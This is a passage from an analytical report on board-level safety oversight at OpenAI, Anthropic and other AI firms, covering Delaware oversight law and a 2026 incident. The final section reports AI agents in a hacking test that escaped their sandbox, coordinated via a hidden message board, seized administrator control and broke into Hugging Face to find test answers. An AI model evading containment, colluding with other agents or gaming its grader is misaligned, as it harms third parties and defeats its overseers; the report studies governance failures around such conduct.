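On paper, these powers are unusually strong for a board committee. But OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". Releasing a new model surely counts, but starting a training run might not. Not For Private Gain also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The scope matters a great deal because OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Hugging Face. If the approval right doesn't cover internal use, the committee could veto a model's launch but have no say in the tests that let it escape.

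### Two formal delays

For more than a year and a half, outsiders had little idea whether the committee had ever delayed anything. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026, Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times, he said, a model was delayed while the committee waited for information it had requested before its final review. He also said the company had not pushed back.

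Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that a board committee at an AI company has slowed a release. The informal delays are as interesting as the formal ones, because a director can ask for a missing test result without accusing anyone of recklessness, and management can hardly object.

But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. A delay could mean two days to rerun a test or two months to rebuild a safeguard. Executives' lack of pushback could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything very expensive.

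The summer of 2026 was a harder test, and the committee's role in it is mostly unknown. Not For Private Gain says it is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures that led up to the Hugging Face attack. Afterward, OpenAI had the committee oversee its investigation. Managers publicly explained the August and September pauses, and the committee may have requested them, approved them, or only heard about them.

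In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on training models with human feedback. He was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He will attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. His appointment appears to satisfy another of the concessions, which required OpenAI to have, by late October, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board.

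Christiano is one of the few directors who could find a flaw in a safety test himself. He is also an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself in that role from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so the government will not have his help with either.

### A Risk Report's route to Anthropic's board

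Anthropic's directors get much of their safety information from the company's Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026 and appears to be the latest, sets out the procedure:

1. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
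3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).
5. Anthropic publishes the report with some redactions. At least 200 employees get the full version.

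The fourth step is very good in one respect: Anthropic's directors get the objections as well as the finished report, so they can ask why management overruled those objections. A finished report tends to hide the arguments that went into it, and directors who saw only that version could easily think everyone agreed. But management has already decided by the time the directors see the objections.

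Anthropic makes one exception, for what it calls marginal risk analysis. Suppose the company concludes that its new model would make a biological attack more likely, but that three rivals already sell models just as helpful to an attacker. It might argue that holding its model back would achieve little. If such an argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public.

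This is a sensible place for the strictest check, because "someone else would do it anyway" is the easiest excuse for a company to believe. But the check could fail in two ways. First, the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major" role, so the first judgment probably falls to the two executives who want approval. Second, the board must consult the LTBT before changing the policy but doesn't need its consent, so it could remove the LTBT's only direct veto over a decision about a model.

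Each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a modest upgrade released the day after that date could go nearly seven months without appearing in a Risk Report. But if Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, which may be well after staff start using the model.

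### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main addition to that legal form. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it had the right to choose grew in stages, from one of five in late 2023 to a majority.

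The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, and the original design gave them one-year terms. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, had joined. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports the appointment of the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October and lists Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, among the other trustees.

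The trust can't dismiss the chief executive. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, an Anthropic spokesperson explained that the trust could not remove any employee, even after it had chosen most of the board. It would have to install directors willing to dismiss the chief executive. That process is slow and very public, and the new directors would also have legal duties to stockholders.

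The trust's lesser powers are probably more useful day to day. Since April 2026 it has been able to order an external review of a Risk Report, public or private, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the reviewers. The trust can also declare that the public version of a report leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. If the report covers a model that can automate AI research, that declaration forces Anthropic to get an external review. Anthropic must brief the trust regularly on training, tests and safeguards, so the trustees should hear about some plans before executives decide on them. Anthropic (2026) has also begun to publish an annual Public Benefit Report, which ends with a commentary from the trust where the trustees can complain in public.

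The trustees' backgrounds suggest that they will be better at judging institutions than models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The power to order reviews partly answers this criticism, since a central banker can commission work he couldn't do himself, though he has to know when to ask for it.

### The founders' share

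Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before it sells stock to the public, shows who would win a serious dispute at the company. The seven co-founders control Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

The founders' share was a late addition. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares Anthropic's seven drafts, the first had no such share and left control with the trust. The share has no expiry date. If the founders can't agree, it votes in the same proportions as everyone else's stock.

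The addition protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to spend less on safety, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* points out that it spreads power across seven people instead of giving it to one. But some of those seven also run the company that the trust is supposed to check. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An older critique from AI Lab Watch, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, said that stockholders could apparently override or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not made public. The filing clears up some of this, and what it reveals supports the critique's concern.

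Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from needing an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominating committee. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that she also chairs the board. Oddly, a trust designed to be independent of management has made it easier for a manager to help choose directors.

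The board has a safety and risk committee, which consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Neither is an Anthropic executive. Narasimhan knows from the drug industry what it is like to wait for a safety review with a valuable product ready to sell, and that experience may be useful on the committee.

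NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* highlights the filing's warning that Anthropic's public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable work. Investors who have read that warning will find it harder to object later. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

The table compares the three bodies that matter most at the two companies.

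| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it | Kolter (chair) and Christiano; also D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as of 2024 | Daniela Amodei (chair) and others; Narasimhan and Liddell form the safety and risk committee | Shah (chair), Bernanke, Fontaine and Stubbs, among others |
| What it receives | Briefings on safety tests; reports on models after release | Risk Reports with internal criticism; reports of policy violations | The same Risk Reports and criticism; briefings on training and tests |
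| How often | For each major release, and "regular" reports | Every three to six months; violations quarterly | Every three to six months, plus "regular" briefings |
| What it can block | A release, and other safety decisions under an unpublished contract | Anything, since it can overrule or dismiss the chief executive | A Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk; the choice of external reviewers |
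| Who can remove members | Probably the Foundation's board | The trust, for the majority it elects; stockholders, for the rest | Probably the other trustees, by not renewing a term |

A board normally picks the members of its own committees, so the Foundation's directors, who include Altman, could probably remove Kolter from the SSC by majority vote.

### Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia

The other signatories of the Accord have agreed to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by January 31. Their existing boards give some idea of where such a committee might fit.

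At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the board's audit and compliance committee has long handled risk. In 2025 Alphabet settled a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust problems by agreeing to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. That committee could also oversee AI safety, although a director recruited to prevent antitrust violations may not be the best person to judge whether a model is safe.

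Meta already has a board committee whose members are hard to remove, but it deals with privacy. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to set up an independent privacy committee. An independent nominating committee chooses its members, and only a supermajority of the board can dismiss them. The commission wanted to limit Mark Zuckerberg's control, since he holds most of the votes at Meta. The same rules would suit a safety committee well, and Meta could adopt them without waiting for a regulator.

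SpaceX took over xAI in 2026 and then went public in an offering that, as The Straits Times notes, concentrated power with Elon Musk. US stock exchanges require even a company with a controlling owner to have an independent audit committee, so SpaceX must have one, but that committee is mostly required to check the accounts. It is less clear which directors, if any, are responsible for the safety of xAI's models.

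In 2025 Nvidia's board had three standing committees, for audit, pay, and nominations and governance. None was devoted to AI safety, which is understandable for a company that mainly sells chips. Nvidia is the only one of the four where no founder or small group controls the vote, so ordinary shareholders could replace a director who neglected safety. At the other three, members of a safety committee would in practice need the founders' continued support, unless the company had rules to protect them, as Meta does for privacy.

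### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board clearly had the legal right to do so. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors had no duty to increase anyone's profits. Altman had helped design this arrangement, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

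The board underestimated how many people could make its decision unworkable. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, wanted Altman back, and so did venture capitalists. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them owned equity in OpenAI, then worth over $80 billion, and the dismissal put that value at risk. Altman returned after five days. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

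The crisis is an imperfect test of safety oversight. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for OpenAI's new board and concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, had caused the dismissal. The directors also gave staff and investors almost no details about their reasons, so people who might have supported them had no basis for doing so. A board that had published evidence of a concealed safety problem might have done better.

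Still, the episode shows that a board's power depends on how much others stand to lose from its decision. Dismissing Altman threatened employees' savings and Microsoft's products. Delaying a model by two weeks threatens much less, which may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance. Directors are probably better served by a modest power they can use repeatedly, such as delaying a release, than by a drastic one they can use only once.

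The SSC's modest power to demand a halt may fail when safety becomes expensive. Suppose it demanded a six-month halt just before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and management refused. The Foundation could enforce the decision by removing the company's directors. But nearly all of them also sit on the Foundation's board, so they would be voting to remove themselves.

Anthropic's clients and investors spent that November asking whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't, but Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could. Israel meant his answer to reassure them, but it would worry someone who wants the trust to be able to stop the company.

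The founders' share makes Israel's answer look more accurate now than it was at the time. If the trust replaced most of the board and the new directors dismissed Dario Amodei, he would keep his vote in Founder LLC as long as he counted as a continuing founder. OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision by threatening to quit, but if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could overrule the trust by voting.

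### What part-time directors can know

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Executives can also mislead a board without meaning to. Not For Private Gain recounts that staff at OpenAI noticed AI agents messaging one another in May 2026 but did not realize what it meant. Even an honest briefing in June would probably have left it out.

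OpenAI and Anthropic both give directors some ways to get information without going through management. OpenAI promised the SSC regular contact with its safety and security teams, and Anthropic's board gets the internal criticism of each Risk Report. Both arrangements depend on an employee having noticed a problem. Internal auditors who report to the board would be a better remedy.

Directors are just as short of time. Surveys suggest that a director of a large American company spends roughly 250 hours a year on one board, or about five hours a week, and those hours also have to cover pay, accounts and lawsuits. Narasimhan and D'Angelo each run another company. Full-time staff could do much of the reading for directors. But Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone at the Foundation worked full-time on overseeing OpenAI, although the Foundation had hired several people for its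 charitable grants.

The Foundation can afford such staff. Its stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion, and four analysts at $500,000 each would cost 0.001% of that each year. The restructuring agreements also require the company to provide personnel at no charge. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This is weak evidence, because he was answering a question about research staff, but it suggests that oversight was not the first thing he associated with the nonprofit.

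OpenAI is ahead on expertise. Kolter and Christiano can argue with researchers on equal terms, while neither member of Anthropic's safety committee comes from AI research. But experts still have only one or two votes, and if too many committee members come from the same small field, they share its friendships and blind spots. One or two specialists among experienced outsiders is probably about right, if the outsiders are willing to ask questions that sound stupid.

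One argument for overlapping boards is that a director who sits on both of OpenAI's boards knows far more about the company than an outside director would. The restructuring also requires the company's directors to put the mission first on safety matters, so in principle both boards should reach the same answer. But directors can nearly always persuade themselves that OpenAI's commercial success serves the mission. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. This doesn't make them bad directors, but it gives them other reasons to want the next model soon.

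The remaining objection applies mainly to Anthropic, whose policy gives the board and the trust most Risk Reports only after the executives have decided. A decent argument for this order is that a board that had to approve every decision would soon approve them all without much thought, and the executives could then share the blame for a bad one. Anthropic can also withdraw a model from customers if the directors object later, but it can't undo what the model has already done. An outside review, such as the one METR published in October, reaches the directors even later. Reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may eventually require this.

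An easier fix would be to tell directors in advance about the riskiest decisions, such as the first large-scale internal use of a more capable model. Anthropic could send the test results and any internal objections to its safety committee and the trust three days beforehand, and let either body ask for more time. Kolter's testimony suggests they would mostly use those days to ask questions.

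## What company law requires of directors

Directors who never ask about safety can, in rare cases, be personally liable for the damage that follows. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's judges have spent thirty years working out how closely a board must watch for dangers inside its company. They require less of directors than most people would expect. But since 2019, a board has taken a legal risk if it has no regular source of information about the safety of its company's main product.

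### A duty to try

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. In 1996 William Allen, who led Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that news of such problems reaches them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court turned this into a test with two parts. Directors break their duty if they

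1. completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or
2. set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, which includes ignoring serious warnings, known as "red flags".

Either way, stockholders have to show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Gross negligence isn't enough. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million after its employees failed to comply with money-laundering rules, and its directors still won because they had set up a compliance program and received reports on it. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

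Procedural rules also make it harder for stockholders to sue directors. Directors owe their duty of oversight to the company, so the claim belongs to the company, as does any money recovered. Since the board normally decides whether a company sues, stockholders must either ask the directors to sue or show that at least half of them could not consider the request impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Stockholders need detailed facts to show this before they can question anyone under oath. They can demand certain company records, but a 2025 change to Delaware law mostly limits them to formal material such as board minutes and presentations, so many cases depend on what the minutes contain.

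Claims that survive this stage usually settle. In July 2025 an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers over privacy failures went to trial, and the parties settled on the second day. Yehonatan Shiman writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that this was perhaps the first such claim against a public company's director to reach trial.

### Contaminated ice cream and a cancer drug

Blue Bell, one of America's largest ice cream makers, recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak killed three people. A stockholder sued, and Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case. The state's Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, an opinion by Chief Justice Strine (2019).

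According to the stockholder, Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about the tests, but the board's minutes from 2014 don't mention them. The directors had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule that managers must report on it. Sanitation came up once that year, when a manager told the directors that an audit had gone well. In March 2015, two days after the company had to recall more products, the board passed a resolution supporting management.

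The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, that government inspectors visited its plants, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine rejected this argument because manuals and inspections showed at most that managers were following some rules, and managers at any company will mention operations at a board meeting. Blue Bell sold little except ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical" and the board had to make a good-faith effort to stay informed about it.

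This made regular safety reporting a legal matter. Strine observed that directors usually win these cases by pointing to a relevant committee, a schedule of reports or an outside auditor, and Blue Bell's board could point to none of them. He left directors wide freedom to design an oversight system and did not ask whether a better one would have prevented the deaths. Foley's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* emphasizes that Blue Bell was privately held. An AI company's directors therefore have this duty even before it lists its shares.

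Clovis Oncology's board had plenty of information and allegedly ignored it. The company had no drugs on the market, and its future depended on a lung cancer treatment. Under the clinical trial's rules, a patient's response counted only if a second scan confirmed that the tumor had shrunk. Clovis told investors that about 60% of patients had responded, but that figure included unconfirmed cases, and its directors saw slides that labeled some results "unconfirmed". The confirmed rate turned out to be as low as 28% to 34%, and the stock fell 70%.

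Slights (2019), the judge in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, let the claim proceed. He wrote that a board must oversee a company more rigorously when outside regulations govern its most important operations. Several directors were experts, including a Harvard professor who had run cancer trials, which made it harder to believe they had misunderstood the slides.

Clovis is probably the most useful precedent for AI companies, because a developer could easily announce that a model had passed a safety test when its directors had seen a slide showing that staff skipped part of the test.

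### Boeing, twice

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Stockholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, did not discuss it regularly, and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, then a Chancery judge, allowed their claim to proceed under both parts of the test.

Boeing's directors settled that November for $237.5 million, one of the largest settlements in a suit of this kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing, not to the victims' families. The company also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

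In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and had not replaced them or recorded the removal. Stockholders sued again, and the same judge, Zurn, dismissed the case on August 13 (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, 2026).

By then Boeing's directors discussed safety at every board meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The stockholders filled 95 pages with warnings from reports the directors had received. Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". A red flag must clearly show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and it must closely resemble what later goes wrong. Reports about debris left in aircraft did not meet this test because they were unrelated to the missing bolts.

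More worryingly, managers told the board in 2023 that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that two years of effort had not produced meaningful improvement. Zurn did not count this as a red flag, because managers were investigating the causes and training staff.

The reforms that followed the crashes therefore protected Boeing's directors in court, but workers still failed to put the bolts back. The law is weak here because a board can hear bad news for years and still meet its duty as long as somebody is working on the problem. The opposite ruling would have been worse, though, because lawyers would advise boards to ask for fewer detailed safety reports if those reports could be used to prove disloyalty.

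Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) presents it as an application of long-standing law, while the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* finds a narrower view of liability than in other recent cases. The decision does not weaken the rule from Blue Bell, because Boeing's board had the kind of system that Blue Bell's board lacked.

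### Officers and sponsors

In January 2023, Laster (2023) ruled in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers, the executives below the board, have the same duty of oversight as directors within their own areas. Stockholders had sued David Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored widespread sexual harassment and committed some himself. Under the ruling, officers must gather information, deal with red flags and report them upward. An officer who receives credible evidence of lawbreaking elsewhere in the company can't ignore it just because it falls outside their area.

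Officers are also liable only for bad faith. The security chief in the earlier example told the board that a monitor covered every session. He would not be liable, because he was honestly mistaken about the forgotten cluster. If he had known about it and kept quiet, he might be liable, but directors who had relied on him in good faith probably would not be. Delaware applies this duty to senior officers, so it would probably cover Anthropic's chief science officer but not the manager of a single safety project.

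The practical threat is smaller than it sounds. Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors five weeks later, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports. The claim against Fairhurst also failed, because the stockholders had not first asked the board to sue him. But judges have continued to apply the oversight duty to officers. In September 2025, one let most of a case proceed against former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent over compliance with federal drug rules, according to Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

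### How the test might apply to an AI company

As of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk (a Caremark claim), according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Detailed descriptions of a board's duties on AI are therefore predictions. *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (Meson, 2026) argues that any decision to build or deploy AI is a "Caremark event". That seems too broad for a retailer with a customer service chatbot, but much more plausible for a company that sells little except frontier models.

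| Question | Facts that would help stockholders | Facts that would help directors |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk central? | Frontier models are nearly the whole business, and a law covers the danger | AI is one product among many, and no specific law applies |
| Did the board have a reporting system? | Directors heard about safety only when managers chose to raise it | A committee received scheduled reports and could question staff |
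| Did the board ignore a warning? | Directors learned that a model had escaped its test environment, did nothing, and it happened again | Directors saw disappointing test results along with a plan to fix the problem |

The first row may decide many cases, because Delaware judges treat legal risks and business risks differently. Directors may not let a company break the law, but they have wide discretion over how much lawful risk it takes. A few years ago, nearly every danger from a frontier model would have counted as a business risk. California's SB 53 has changed this by requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A board that knowingly let its company skip a required test would now be much easier to sue than one that had set a weak standard.

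Anthropic and OpenAI would probably both pass on the second row. Anthropic's board has a safety committee and receives regular Risk Reports. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, while its restructuring agreements require the company's own board to have committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. A stockholder could argue that the company's directors had no safety reporting system of their own, but would probably lose, because most of those directors also sit on the Foundation's board and judges let directors design their own arrangements.

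The third row matters most after a first accident. Until the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI's directors could have said they had no clear warning that a model might break into another company's systems. They can no longer say that, just as Boeing's directors could not claim surprise after the first crash. OpenAI's pauses and its committee's investigation would give the directors a strong defense after a similar incident, even if those measures proved inadequate.

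These duties protect stockholders. If a model caused terrible harm to people outside the company but cost its developer very little, a lawsuit under *Caremark* would recover very little, and the victims would have to sue under other laws.

### Profit, public benefit and OpenAI's mission

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its stockholders. In a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI's business, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute does not set weights for the three. Directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest meet this requirement unless no person of sound judgment would approve their decision.

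Company law allows directors to put safety first but rarely forces them to. Anthropic's board could delay a model for six months at a cost of billions, and an investor would struggle to challenge the decision. A worried member of the public would have even less chance of challenging a decision to release the model immediately.

OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety and security decisions is much stricter because directors may not balance the mission against other interests. Not For Private Gain calls it the most important concession the attorneys general obtained. In practice, its main effect could be on what people put in writing. Minutes showing that directors refused a delay because it would hurt quarterly revenue would be strong evidence of a violation. Careful directors would instead write that an earlier release benefits humanity, which would be hard to disprove.

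### Who can sue, and in which state

Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. At a company worth $500 billion, that is $10 billion of stock. Once the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough. An ordinary *Caremark* claim has no such minimum.

The people with the right to sue directors are therefore mostly investors, who often stand to gain from a faster release. At OpenAI the main exception is the Foundation, but it would mostly be suing its own directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware don't have this conflict. They negotiated the mission-only rule and are best placed to enforce it.

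American courts generally judge directors by the law of the state where their company is incorporated. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require stockholders to own up to 3% of the shares before suing on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $30 billion of stock. In Nevada, directors are generally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. A board like Blue Bell's, which allegedly never asked about food safety, would probably face less risk of liability there.

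Delaware makes it fairly easy for companies to move their incorporation to another state. Its Supreme Court allowed a company controlled by the investor Gregory Maffei to move to Nevada, although stockholders objected that the move would shield him and the directors from future lawsuits (Morris James, 2026). An AI company that moved could make its directors harder to sue, but it would still have to follow California's rules for frontier developers.

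## Where internal oversight failed in 2026

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had a safety framework, an advisory group, security monitoring and a board committee that could halt a release. Its AI agents still got around the company's controls, on and off, for nearly eight weeks. By the time staff understood what was happening, the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

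### From the first message to the technical report

The agents behind the break-in were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment that OpenAI had built to keep them off the internet. They got online through flaws in a shared service for installing software, then used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in and look for the test's answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain.

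The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and the post that summarized it, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who had the warning | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left a note for other agents in the shared service, which became a message board | Probably nobody | Nothing |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission | An unnamed internal team, which also saw the messages | Unknown |
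| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff, who traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | The agents crashed the service, and staff found that they had taken administrator control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | Rebuilt the service and told its maker about the flaw |
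| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | The same responders, presumably | Unclear who approved the restart |
| July 8 | Agents got back online and built a new message board | Probably nobody | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Stopped the attack itself |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
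| July 19 | A security tool flagged strange activity inside OpenAI | Security responders | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | Responders and executives | Told Hugging Face, then the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its technical report | Everyone | METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published their own report the same day |

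### The gate, the owner and the board

OpenAI was not going to release the research model, so no release review applied to it. OpenAI ran the hacking tests to inform release decisions about other models, and it had no published approval step for the tests themselves. The Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold does apply during development, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts thought the attack showed critical cyber capability. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rating for the research model. It stopped using the model on July 25, and the first model it publicly described as possibly Critical was Astra, in August.

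The closest thing to a gate was the decision to resume testing on July 7. Responders knew by then that agents had seized administrator control of a company system. They closed the route the agents had used and let the tests continue, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day. A proper gate would also have required someone to explain why the agents had taken control of the system and whether they would try again.

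The message board is the clearest case of a warning that nobody was responsible for handling. One team saw it in late May, and on-call staff identified it on June 27. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know it existed or understand why agents talking to each other mattered. OpenAI has not explained whether either group of employees tried to pass on what it knew.

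The June 27 decision looks terrible in hindsight, but it is understandable. As KQED put it, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the building. Staff can easily take a security alarm set off by a hacking test as a sign that the test is working. A security engineer may also see an odd test where an alignment researcher would see a model breaking its instructions. OpenAI now accepts that such behavior does not fit neatly into its old categories of safety and security incidents.

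The delay also affected the model, which was still in training while the message board and the unauthorized internet access existed. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to access, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. A firm response in May might therefore have improved the model's behavior as well as the server's security.

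It is unknown whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) heard about any of this before the break-in. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the SSC on its new controls. The company later added that the committee was overseeing its review. The technical report describes the committee's general duties but includes no finding, question or instruction from the committee, so it is unclear whether the directors were demanding or only listened to briefings.

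The most important missing date is when the SSC learned of the takeover that responders discovered on July 5. If management told the directors that week, they had a chance to question the restart. Otherwise, the committee couldn't use its power to halt things because it didn't know about the takeover.

### An alarm about a different attack

OpenAI's July statement credited its own security team with discovering the activity. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters account that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. The two accounts are compatible because the July 19 alarm concerned an attack on OpenAI's own network, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating that attack, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted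 Hugging Face, which recognized them.

None of OpenAI's alarms detected the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone that weekend, the company would probably have learned the truth from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token". In July, the company already monitored much of its training and internal coding this way, but not these tests. However, OpenAI has since improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, which makes the incident an easy case for it. An alert also might not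 have stopped the break-in, since staff let the test continue after one fired on June 27.

### OpenAI's explanation and its repairs

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to four habits: cheating, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found an answer, because they wrongly believed that the grader would check how they found it.

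The company also admits that it failed to extend the safeguards on its commercial products to these tests and that it responded poorly to early signs. Its August technical report says that some of those signs "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post from the same month says they "should have". The blog post is more candid on this point, but it leaves out the June 27 decision.

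OpenAI announced a long list of repairs. The table sorts the main ones by the part of the oversight system they changed.

| What changed | Action | Progress by August 26 |
|---|---|---|
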